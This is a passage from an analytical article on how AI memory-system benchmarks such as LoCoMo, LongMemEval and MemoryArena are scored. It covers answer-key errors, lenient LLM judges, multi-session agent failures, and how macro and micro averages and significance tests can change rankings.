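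Some mismatches come from the product itself. Hindsight is designed for exchanges from a conversation, and when the testers gave it whole papers, it rejected the three largest. The testers kept such results because a developer using the default settings would run into the same limits.

### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

Errors in LoCoMo's reference answers affect even careful tests. penfieldlabs checked the answers to the 1,540 non-adversarial questions and counted 99 errors (6.4%) that would affect a score. For example, one reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker in the conversation mentions only "this beauty", and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears in the text someone used to search for a stock photo, which no memory system reads.

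In another question, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives the Sunday, so a system that works out the date correctly loses the mark. The key attributes statements to the wrong speaker in 24 questions, so a system that correctly tracks who said what also loses marks.

Because the answer key contains mistakes, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% under a strict judge. The scores reported for Zep and ZeroMemory are higher. A system can exceed this limit only if it repeats some of the key's mistakes, the judge accepts replies that don't match the key, or the testers corrected or removed questions. Mem0's 92.5% is just below the limit, which leaves almost no room for genuine errors.

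penfieldlabs is the account of Penfield, which sells a product that Penfield calls "Persistent Memory for AI Assistants". The company benefits if its rivals' scores look unreliable. But it published all 99 errors along with its scripts, so anyone can check them against the conversations.

Other companies have made similar complaints. Zep lists wrong speakers, questions about details that the photo captions don't contain, and questions with more than one right answer, such as the date of a camping trip when the person went in both July and August. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, write that they had found many of the errors before they saw the 6.4% estimate. They also sell a memory system, xmemory, so they have a commercial interest in agreeing, but the examples hold up regardless of who reports them.

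Other benchmarks have errors too. penfieldlabs cites earlier research that found an average error rate of 3.3% across ten major machine-learning benchmarks, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. An error rate of 6.4% makes little difference when one system scores 90% and another 60%, but it can easily decide the order of two systems that are two points apart.

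### A judge that accepts vague answers

penfieldlabs also tested the judge. For each of the 1,540 questions it generated an answer that was on the right topic but deliberately wrong, then had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers with the settings and prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It was much better with specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, and caught about 89% of those. Vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail usually passed.

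This favours a particular kind of bad memory. A system whose search finds the right conversation but loses the detail might reply that the user "takes medication for blood pressure", and a lenient judge could accept that when the question was about the dose. Two invented systems, each answering 100 questions, show what this can do to a ranking, assuming the judge accepts every correct answer:

| System | Right | Wrong | Score from the judge |
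|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose mistakes are specific | 80 | 20 | about 82 |
| B, whose mistakes are vague | 60 | 40 | about 85 |

System B wins although it gets 20 more questions wrong.

penfieldlabs concludes that score differences below 63% mean nothing, which goes too far. The 63% is the share of vague wrong answers that pass, so it inflates a score only to the extent that a system gives such answers. How often real systems do so is unknown from this test. GPT-4o's agreement with human experts on LongMemEval, above 97%, suggests that a stronger judge with better instructions makes fewer mistakes on ordinary replies, but it doesn't show how that judge would cope with deliberately vague ones. Penfield proposes that a judge should have to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers before anyone uses it.

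Sheverev and colleagues checked their own judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against people. The judge marked each answer against a list of facts that it had to contain. People then compared 112 pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them or how Gemini had scored them. Leaving out the pairs that people called a tie, the judge and the people agreed as follows:

| Gap between the judge's two scores (out of 10) | Agreed with people |
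|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 11 of 22 |
| 2 to 4 points | 9 of 10 |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 |

The judge did no better than chance on pairs of systems with close scores. The samples are small, but large score gaps held up well, and rankings from three different judge models largely agreed.

### Is it memory or inference?

Petrov and colleagues object that some LoCoMo questions have no answer in the conversation. One question is what John's financial status might be, and the correct answer is listed as "Middle-class or wealthy", based on his remark that his children have so much while others don't. The question about Caroline and Dr. Seuss is similar, since she never mentions him. Petrov and colleagues argue that such questions favor systems with a better reasoning model rather than better memory.

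They're right that a wrong answer to these questions doesn't show whether memory failed. But both examples come from LoCoMo's open-domain category, which has only 96 of the 1,540 questions and so can shift a micro average by about six points at most. That is still more than the gap between many vendors in the first table. Users also want an assistant to draw sensible conclusions from what it remembers, so these questions are worth asking and scoring separately.

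### When the whole history fits in the window

LongMemEval-S's histories of about 115,000 tokens nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window, but many current models can read 200,000 to a million tokens. These models can read a whole history, or one of LoCoMo's shorter conversations, without any memory system, so penfieldlabs calls LongMemEval-S a test of the context window.

Its main evidence comes from Mastra, whose developers found that GPT-4o scored 60.20% with the full history and 84.23% with Mastra's memory system. Condensing the history raised the score by 24 points even though the full history already fitted into the window. Giving GPT-4o only the relevant sessions similarly raised its score in the 2024 tests. This advantage should shrink as models get better at long texts, and the AgingBench results on simple lookups suggest that it already has.

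A score of 94% on LongMemEval-S means little without the full-context baseline for the same answering model, which the leaderboard tables in Mem0's comparison don't include. If the baseline also scored 94%, the memory system wouldn't have improved the answers, though it could still be worth buying. Reading 115,000 tokens for every question is slow and expensive, and a system that matched the baseline with a few thousand would save most of that time and money. Buyers need the token count alongside the accuracy to see this.

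Longer benchmarks avoid the problem. On BEAM's conversations of 10 million tokens, Vectorize reports 64.1% for Hindsight, 40.6% for its rival Honcho, 26.6% for LIGHT (the system from BEAM's paper) and 24.9% for plain retrieval. Mem0 reports 48.6% for its own system. These are also vendors' figures, so the same doubts about set-ups apply, but the scores are far apart and well below the ceiling.

### What the benchmarks are still good for

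LoCoMo and LongMemEval are public, cheap to run and well known in the field. The audit was possible only because anyone can download LoCoMo's questions and answers. Public tests also let outsiders check a product's claims. According to Vectorize, someone who reran MemPalace's LongMemEval test found that plain text search put the right session in the top five results 96.6% of the time. The product's distinctive features lowered that figure, to 89.4% with its "rooms" switched on and 84.2% with its compression.

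The benchmarks are also useful for identifying systems that don't work, and even simple recall questions help with this. Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on their own questions. On the easiest lookups, every memory system scored at least 7.1 out of 10, while the answering model without any memory scored 1.5. They conclude that such questions mainly confirm that a system stores and retrieves text at all. On the full set of questions at the 30,000-character target, plain retrieval, Theoria and Mem0 were statistically tied, but plain retrieval clearly beat Hindsight, Cognee and the graph-only version of Graphiti, by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

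Vendors' own benchmarks can also favour their products. On a test that Petrov and colleagues designed, xmemory scored 97.10%, against 80.16% to 87.24% for its rivals. xmemory stores memories as structured records, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the test concentrates on structured facts and leaves out much of open-ended conversation. In September 2026 the top entry on DolphinBench, Mem0's own benchmark, was an agent using Mem0. Both tests may measure something useful, but a buyer is even less likely to spot a favourable choice of questions in them than in LoCoMo, where competitors have been looking for one for two years.

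## What does MemoryArena measure that recall questions miss?

A recall question, such as "What dose do I take?", tells the system what to look for. MemoryArena instead gives an agent (a model that takes actions, such as searching a shop and buying things) a task that runs over several sessions. The agent needs information from earlier sessions to get the later ones right, but nobody asks it about them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, tested twelve set-ups and found average success rates between 12% and 23%. Part of the difficulty has little to do with memory, and the published tests only partly separate that part from failures of memory.

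### Buying a television, a soundbar and a wall mount

Every task starts with an empty memory. At the start of a session, the memory system searches its store for anything relevant to the current step and adds it to the agent's prompt. The agent acts until the step is done, and the memory system then stores the agent's actions and their results. In the next session, the agent's only information about previous steps comes from the store. For the full-context baseline, the store is the whole record of actions and results.

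In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products in a fixed order from a simulated online shop, within a total budget. In one task, it buys a television, then a soundbar, then a wall mount. The instructions for the third step include the rules that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount (one on a movable arm), not a low-profile one, and that a Dolby Atmos soundbar goes with a low-profile mount. They don't include which soundbar the agent bought.

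In the second session, the agent had bought a compact Sony soundbar. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-5-mini chose an articulating mount. With BM25, a keyword search, the same model received a list of mounts and the compatibility rules, but no record of the soundbar. It wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know which soundbar it had bought, and it chose a low-profile mount.

The search failed because the request was about mounts and the missing fact was about a soundbar. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in more elaborate systems. In one shopping task, MemoryOS returned notes on products the agent had looked at in an earlier step but not on the one it bought, and the agent then chose an incompatible design. SimpleMem returned notes from both correct and incorrect attempts, and the agent bought a berry-flavoured item that the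 rules excluded. Questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval usually share a subject with the remark that answers them, so they rarely expose this problem.

### The five task sets

MemoryArena has 701 tasks made up of 4,850 steps, and each step is one session. The travel and search step counts below come from *GAAMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system.

| Task set | Tasks | Steps | What a later step depends on |
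|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 900 | Products already bought |
| Group travel | 270 | 1,869 | Plans of earlier travellers |
| Progressive web search | 221 | 1,641 | Answers to earlier clues |
| Mathematics | 40 | 354 | Results already derived |
| Physics | 20 | 86 | Results already derived |

In the travel tasks, one person's plan is already final and others join one by one, with conditions that refer to earlier travellers. For example, Jasmine wants a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's third-day lunch, at a restaurant with a higher rating. That lunch cost $48, so breakfast has to cost between $43.20 and $52.80. MemGPT (listed in the results under its newer name, Letta) returned a summary of about 3,000 characters that included the lunch, and the agent found a restaurant at $45. When given the full history of about 20,000 characters, the agent picked one at $19.

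MemGPT did worse for another traveller, Noah. Its summary left out the trip's date and starting point, so the agent searched for flights from New York in March 2026, although the group was leaving St. Petersburg in March 2022.

For the mathematics and physics tasks, experts split the derivations of main results in research papers into chains of smaller results, each with a checked answer. Each task took them 8 to 10 hours.

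The web search tasks depend less clearly on memory. For each task, a language model split a hard question with many clues into parts. Its instructions required every part to be self-contained and answerable independently, which is almost the opposite of what the benchmark is for. In one task, the opening part asks for a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent answered Barack Obama, spent the following sessions checking clues about him, and gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence. The final session also repeats the whole original question, so an agent can answer correctly after failing every part. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its own memory system on only the other four task sets.

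### What counts as success

He and colleagues report two main measures. The success rate (SR) is the share of tasks the agent completes. The progress score (PS) gives credit for each step. With $N$ tasks, where task $i$ has $n_i$ steps, the agent passes $p_i$ of them, and $c_i$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if not:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{n_i}.$$

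An agent that bought five of the six products correctly in every shopping task would have a PS of 0.83 and an SR of 0.

The definition of success varies by task set. In shopping and travel, the whole bundle or plan has to be right, but in search, mathematics and physics only the last step counts, so SR can be higher than PS. With BM25, the agent reached an SR of 0.28 on search but a PS of only 0.09. It found many final answers without getting the earlier parts right, so search success is weak evidence that the agent used its memory.

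In travel, almost no agent gets even one traveller's plan completely right, so He and colleagues add a soft progress score (sPS). If step $j$ of task $i$ has $m_{ij}$ conditions and the plan meets $q_{ij}$ of them, then

$$\text{sPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\frac{q_{ij}}{m_{ij}}.$$

### Memory systems against the full history

In the main comparison, GPT-5.1-mini is the agent throughout and only the memory changes. The table gives success rates.

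| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Letta | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Mem0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Mem0, graph version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| BM25 search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
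| Embedding search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| MemoRAG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GraphRAG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Embedding search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, did best. All four retrieval systems averaged more than the full-context baseline, while Letta, both versions of Mem0, and ReasoningBank (which stores lessons from past attempts) averaged less. These are macro averages, so the 20 physics problems count as much as the 270 trips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full history averaged 0.19, the same as BM25 and MemoRAG, but with a different pattern of successes.

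MemoryArena reports that external memory gave consistent gains in search and formal reasoning. Its table supports this for search, where seven of the eight systems beat the full history. The log of a single search step can exceed 120,000 tokens, so showing the agent less can help a lot. In mathematics, however, only embedding search beat the full history, while GraphRAG matched it and the other six did worse. In physics, the difference between scores of 0.45 and 0.60 is three problems.

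External memory was also slower. GPT-5.1-mini averaged 74 seconds per step with the full history and 90 to 133 seconds with a memory system.

The MemoryArena paper suggests two reasons why adding a memory system often didn't help. A model reasons well over a complete, consistent record, but memory systems give it compressed or reordered fragments. The agent also hasn't been trained to query the memory or use what it retrieves. Reviewers at ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that no experiment tested either idea. The authors replied that these were plausible explanations meant to guide later work.

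### Longer chains

Agents did worse on later steps than on earlier ones in every environment, whatever memory they used. In search, the full-context agents declined fastest as the logs grew longer. In travel and formal reasoning, where an agent needs an exact earlier price, time slot or formula, systems that retrieve original text declined more slowly than those that rewrite it.

For travel, the authors also sorted conditions by how many earlier decisions they depend on. A full-context agent met them at these rates, each calculated only over cases where the earlier conditions in the chain were right:

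| Dependency distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the five rates gives about 0.0008, so the agent would complete fewer than one such chain in a thousand. The agent had the whole history in its prompt, so no search or summary step had dropped any of it. It also failed more than half the conditions at distance zero, which shouldn't require another traveller's plan.

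The zero in the travel column is therefore weak evidence about memory. Each trip has about seven travellers to plan for, with about eight conditions each, so a successful trip must meet roughly 55 conditions. An agent that met each condition 92% of the time, independently, would complete about 1% of trips. Li and colleagues' system came close to this, with a soft progress score of 91.87% and 0.74% of trips completed (two out of 270).

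### What happened when the agent received correct earlier results

One reviewer asked whether the agent succeeds when it has all the information it needs from earlier steps. He et al. replied that perfect memory is hard to define for these tasks, because useful memory includes methods as well as facts, but they ran two approximations with the full-context agent. One supplied the correct results of all earlier steps and replaced the long logs with short summaries of the method. The other supplied only the correct results.

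| | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original success rate | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Gain from correct results and short summaries | +0.016 | +0.050 | +0.05 or +0.54 | +0.16 |
| Gain from correct results alone | +0.007 | +0.000 | +0.007 | +0.006 |

The search figure is uncertain because the paper gives +0.05, while the authors' reply to the reviewer gives +0.54, twice. The reply also says that search improved especially, which fits 0.54 but not 0.05, since 0.05 is a smaller gain than in mathematics. But both texts say that overall success remained low, which would be odd if search had risen to 0.60. If the larger number is right, long logs were the main obstacle in search, and a memory system that condensed them well could remove most of that obstacle.

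Outside search, this interpretation doesn't depend on the misprint. Giving agents only the correct earlier results changed almost nothing, so mistakes carried forward from earlier steps can't explain most failures. Short summaries raised success in mathematics from 0.26 to 0.42. In shopping and travel, agents given both the correct earlier results and a short summary still failed at least 95% of the time, so better memory would not have been enough to complete those tasks.

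In the shopping tasks, agents can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with earlier sessions. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest suitable brightening cream. GPT-5-mini opened the first plausible product and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back, checked the others and found one at $13.45.

A careful agent could even do fairly well at shopping with no memory. Each step offers the right product, two compatible ones that are worse on price or rating, and two incompatible ones. Suppose an agent ignores its earlier purchases and always takes the best of the five on price or rating. If compatibility is unrelated to price or rating, its choice will be compatible, and therefore right, three times in five. The agent would get the first product right and 60% of the other five, for a PS of 0.67 and, since $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, an SR of about 0.08. This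 rough calculation leaves out the budget, but GPT-5.1-mini with the full history scored only 0.58 and 0.01. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the agent without memory, at 0.79 and 0.12.

The main comparison has no agent without memory, which would have tested this directly. Another reviewer asked for a version without session breaks, to measure how much the breaks hurt performance. He et al. declined because a single long session would add the difficulties of handling long text. They also say that they can't inspect the storage and retrieval steps of several commercial systems. So MemoryArena can show that an agent with a given memory fails at a task, but usually not whether the memory was at fault. *WorldMemArena*, a later benchmark with 400 tasks, marks the facts, updates and distractors in each task so that testers can distinguish failures in writing, maintaining, retrieving and using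 memories.

### Does a high LoCoMo score predict failure here?

The abstract of He and colleagues' paper says that agents with near-saturated scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo perform poorly on MemoryArena, but the paper's experiments don't include a LoCoMo run for these agents. Mem0 does report a LoCoMo score of 92.5% for its own product, with a different set-up. The abstract's claim is plausible, given how simple most LoCoMo questions are, but it rests on comparing scores that different configurations got on different tests.

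LoCoMo and MemoryArena scores aren't on the same scale. LoCoMo averages scores on single questions, while MemoryArena's success rate (SR) in shopping counts a bundle only if all six steps are correct. An agent that got 90% of independent steps right would complete about 53% of the bundles, so a lower score on MemoryArena doesn't by itself show lower ability.

In the MemoryArena paper, average success was 12% to 23%, and the memory agents did slightly worse than the full-context baseline with the same model. Du's survey reports that models that score near the maximum on LoCoMo drop to 40–60% on MemoryArena, and that replacing an active memory agent with a full-context baseline cuts task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Neither result is in the paper, and the second contradicts its comparison of memory agents with the baseline.

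### Results with newer models

During the review, He and colleagues reran part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the full history, it completed 13% of shopping tasks and no trips, but it met 89% of the travel conditions, up from 52% for GPT-5.1-mini. With memory systems, it met only 12% to 47% of those conditions. Memory systems helped again in search, where MemoRAG raised success from 0.06 to 0.35. The stronger model thus strengthened the case for using the full history where that was already competitive, but retrieval still helped where the logs are very long.

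Li and colleagues published results with more recent models in September 2026:

| Agent and memory | Shopping | Travel | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra, full history | 0.0% | not reported | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full history | 0.0% | 0.4% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mem0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState | 5.3% | 0.7% | 37.5% | 60.0% |

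FlowState, their own system, records the agent's decisions, the reasons for them and links to the original tool results. The prompt contains an index of short summaries, and the agent opens an entry when it needs one. On average, this beat the full history by 4.55 points and used 43.2% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues used a related idea in MAGE, which stores the task as a tree of steps. A failed attempt becomes a side branch that no longer affects later decisions. They report average success 7.8 to 20.4 points above the systems they compared it with. Both sets of results come from developers testing their own systems, but they fit the wall-mount example, where the agent needed a record of what it had bought and similarity search didn't supply one.

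Scores from different papers are still hard to compare. GPT-5.6-terra had a shopping PS of 0.34 in Li and colleagues' test, while the older GPT-5.1-mini had 0.58 in the original, so the set-ups probably differ. *GAAMA* departs further from the original test by putting the reference answer into memory after every step, which turns the search tasks into a test of recall. It also drops the shopping tasks, because the prompts don't include the prices and ratings that determine the right product.

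We learn even less about memory from tests with weaker agents. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), which used the small model Qwen3-8B, every memory system met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the travel conditions. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) compared four systems, using GPT-5-mini as the agent, and recorded no successful trips and one successful shopping task out of 150. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better on tasks limited by the agent's planning.

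## How can an average hide a change of ranking?

In MemoryArena's results, three search methods have the same average success rate, 0.17, although one completes seven times as many web searches as another. A tester calculates an average by multiplying each category's score by a weight and adding up the results. If two systems each score higher than the other in some categories, the weights determine which one has the higher average.

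### How the weights pick a winner

Suppose a benchmark has $C$ categories. System A scores $a_k$ in category $k$, system B scores $b_k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The aggregate score of A is

$$S_A = \sum_{k=1}^{C} w_k a_k,$$

and its lead over B is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_{k=1}^{C} w_k (a_k - b_k).$$

In a micro average, the weight of a category is its share of the questions. In a macro average, each of the $C$ categories has weight $1/C$. If A is ahead of B in every category, A has the higher average with any weights. If each system is ahead in some category, some weights put A first and others put B first.

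This happens on LoCoMo. *MemSIF* (2026), which presents a memory system of that name, compared it with ten other set-ups. With the small model Qwen3-8B, two of them scored as follows (differences use unrounded scores):

| Category | Share of questions | Full history | SimpleMem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 54.6% | 86.5% | 75.4% | +11.1 |
| Multi-hop | 18.3% | 58.2% | 61.6% | −3.4 |
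| Temporal | 20.8% | 44.4% | 47.5% | −3.1 |
| Open-domain | 6.2% | 33.3% | 45.8% | −12.4 |
| Micro average | | 69.2% | 65.2% | +4.0 |
| Macro average | | 55.6% | 57.5% | −2.0 |

The full history scores lower than SimpleMem in three of the four categories but four points higher in the micro average. Single-hop questions make up 54.6% of the total, so its 11.1-point lead there adds 6.1 points to the average, while the other three categories together subtract only 2.0. In the macro average, the 96 open-domain questions count as much as the 841 single-hop ones, and SimpleMem scores higher.

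### The break-even weight

With only two categories, we can work out exactly where the winner changes. Say A leads by $g$ points in category 1, B leads by $h$ points in category 2, and category 1 has weight $w$. Then

$$S_A - S_B = wg - (1-w)h,$$

which is zero when

$$w^* = \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

A wins if category 1 has more weight than the break-even weight $w^*$, which is B's lead divided by the sum of the two leads. If the leads are equal, category 1 must make up more than half of the total. If A's lead is three times B's, anything over a quarter is enough.

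Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, reports LongMemEval results for the memory system MemStrata, which Yadav's company makes. An older version of it got 420 of the 500 questions right, and the rival system Letta got 387. But on the 30 questions about preferences, Letta got 26 right and MemStrata 20. Both ran with tight limits on retrieved text (7,000 tokens for MemStrata and 8,000 for Letta), though their set-ups didn't match in every detail.

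MemStrata therefore leads by 8.3 points on the other 470 questions, and Letta leads by 20 points on preference questions. Their averages would be equal if these made up 8.3 / (8.3 + 20), or about 29%, of the benchmark. Preference questions make up 6% of LongMemEval, so MemStrata is well ahead on average. If the scores held up, an assistant that spent a third of its time recommending restaurants and films would do better with Letta.

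### Three systems with the same average

The MemoryArena tie arises in the same way, but across more categories. The table gives the success rates from the ICML proceedings version of the paper by He and colleagues, with the number of tasks in brackets. The last column is a micro average calculated from those counts.

| Memory | Shopping (150) | Travel (270) | Search (221) | Maths (40) | Physics (20) | Macro average | Micro average |
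|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 11.0% |
| MemoRAG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 9.4% |
| GraphRAG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 4.3% |
| Embedding search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.1% |

GraphRAG is ahead of BM25 by 0.20 in physics and 0.05 in maths, and BM25 is ahead by 0.24 in search. These differences almost cancel in the macro average, which weights each domain equally. Physics gets 20% of the weight there but only 3% in the micro average, because it has 20 of the 701 tasks. In total, BM25 completes about 77 tasks and GraphRAG about 30.

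Embedding search beats BM25 on the macro average, 0.20 to 0.17, but loses on the micro average, 10.1% to 11.0%. Neither average is more correct. The macro average suits someone who cares equally about all five kinds of task. The micro average would suit someone whose work contains them in the same proportions as MemoryArena, but probably nobody's does.

The three-way tie does not appear in every version of He and colleagues' paper. Their maths and physics results differ between versions, and in another version BM25 and MemoRAG average 0.19 while GraphRAG stays at 0.17.

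### Could the difference be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much. For a system that gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of the time, the score from a sample falls within roughly two standard errors of the score the system would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. For a system that scores 80%:

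| Number of questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (all of LongMemEval) | 1.8 points | 76% to 84% |
| 133 (its multi-session questions) | 3.5 points | 73% to 87% |
| 30 (its preference questions) | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
| 20 (MemoryArena's physics tasks) | 8.9 points | 62% to 98% |

The error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Each category contains only some of the benchmark's questions, so its score is noisier than the average, and a change of ranking within a category is harder to detect.

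A tester can estimate the standard error of the gap between two systems as $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. In physics, BM25 solved 8 of the 20 tasks and GraphRAG solved 12. That 20-point gap has a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be luck. In search, BM25 leads by 24 points, with a standard error of about 3 because there are 221 tasks. BM25 is therefore better than GraphRAG at these searches (with this agent), but we don't know whether GraphRAG is better at physics. He and colleagues later repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but left out both systems, so the rerun doesn't settle the question.

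The macro average makes this problem worse. Solving one more physics problem raises it by a point, as much as completing 11 more web searches. Embedding search's lead over BM25 amounts to two or three physics problems. SimpleMem's two-point macro lead on LoCoMo is also smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, which comes mostly from the 96 open-domain questions. Its deficit in the micro average is more reliable.

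### Paired tests

Systems usually answer the same questions, but combining their standard errors treats them as if they had answered different ones. A paired test takes the shared questions into account. It counts only those on which the systems disagree, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each would be right on about half of the counted questions, as if a fair coin had decided each one.

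Let $d$ be the number of questions on which the systems disagree, and $r$ the number of those won by the system with fewer wins. McNemar's exact test, which *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses, then gives

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,d-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{d}{k}.$$

Any result above 1 counts as 1. The value $p$ is the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good systems. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when $p$ is below 0.05.

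Yadav ran this test on a newer version of MemStrata, which got 463 LongMemEval questions right, and on Letta with a higher text limit, which got 438. Both were right on 422 questions and both were wrong on 21. Of the other 57, MemStrata alone was right on 41 and Letta alone on 16. The test gives $p = 0.00126$, and the 95% interval for MemStrata's lead of five percentage points runs from 2.0 to 7.8. Treating the two scores as separate samples would have widened the interval to about 1.3 to 8.7. Yadav points out that the company used the same questions during development, which no significance test can correct for.

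GraphRAG's four-problem lead over BM25 on the 20 physics problems can't reach significance in a paired test, even on the most generous assumption. If GraphRAG solved every problem that BM25 solved and four more, they would differ on only those four problems, and $p$ would be 0.125.

Letta's lead of six questions on preferences is of borderline statistical significance. If MemStrata never beat it on any of the 30 questions, the split would be 6 to 0 and $p$ would be 0.03. If MemStrata won just one, the split would be 7 to 1 and $p$ would be 0.07. Preferences also stand out only because they are the one category of six in which Letta was ahead, and looking through six categories gives six chances to find a lucky gap. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to 0.008, which even a 6 to 0 split doesn't meet. The 29% break-even weight is therefore a reason to test both systems on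 more preference questions, but not yet enough reason to buy Letta.

Paired tests can also show that a small overall gain is real. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), a full memory set-up scored 4.0 points higher than its baseline on LongMemEval-S, with a paired interval of 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gain came mainly from 34 questions for which the baseline had failed to retrieve some of the evidence. On those, the full set-up gained 18 correct answers and lost none. By contrast, the interval for a one-point difference between two answering models included zero. The audit also found no evidence of a difference between its two strongest set-ups, but notes that this doesn't prove they are equal.

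All these intervals cover only uncertainty from the choice of questions. *MemEye* (2026), a benchmark for memory of images, says that its intervals leave out uncertainty from the judge model. This uncertainty can reverse a close result. When Yadav's judge saw only the reference answers, MemStrata got 463 right and the full-context baseline got 464. When the judge could also check the original conversation, MemStrata got 475 and the baseline got 470. Yadav treats neither gap as decisive. A much clearer difference is that the baseline needed about 4.7 times as much text as MemStrata.

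### Why LoCoMo's 1,540 questions count for less

The standard error formula assumes independent questions, and LoCoMo's aren't, since about 154 of them share each conversation. A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If each group has $m$ questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

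For a score of 80%, a hypothetical correlation of only 0.02 between results on questions about the same conversation would raise LoCoMo's standard error from 1.0 to about 2.1 points. The 1,540 questions would then give as much information as about 380 independent ones. Comparing two systems on the same questions removes some of this added error when both do poorly on the same conversations.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which *MemSIF* uses. Each round draws ten conversations at random from LoCoMo's ten, with repeats allowed, takes all their questions, and recalculates the difference between the two systems. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, MemSIF led SimpleMem by 2.29 points on LoCoMo, with an interval of 0.45 to 5.03.

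*MemSIF* used 470 questions from LongMemEval-S, and LoCoMo has more than three times as many. If LoCoMo's questions were independent, its intervals should have been about 45% narrower, but they were only 22% to 25% narrower. The comparison is rough because the size of the lead also varied, but it is consistent with LoCoMo's questions overlapping in what they test. Yadav doesn't run a significance test on LoCoMo. He gives an interval of 3.83 to 7.06 points for a 5.39-point gain and describes it as limited to these ten conversations.

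Clustering affects some benchmarks much more than others. In *DMV-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' visual memory, accounting for it made one interval roughly seven times as wide, from 35.2–36.4 to 31.3–39.4. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark about research ideas, accounting for it widened the intervals by only 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

Large leads remain statistically significant after clustering more often than small ones. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which tests whether agents delete information on request, resampled whole histories in the same way. The memory system LangMem was 2.5 points ahead of the full-context baseline, with an interval of −2.4 to 7.6, which the paper treats as a tie. Its lead of 14.5 points over SimpleMem had an interval of 9.5 to 19.8.

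### Macro average, worst category or full profile?

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction*, prefer macro averages on LoCoMo because one large category of simple questions dominates the overall average. (These are the single-hop questions, which they call open-domain, a common mislabelling.) That objection is fair, but weighting the categories equally is also a choice. It makes each open-domain question count almost nine times as much as each single-hop question, although open-domain questions test memory the least and are the easiest to dispute.

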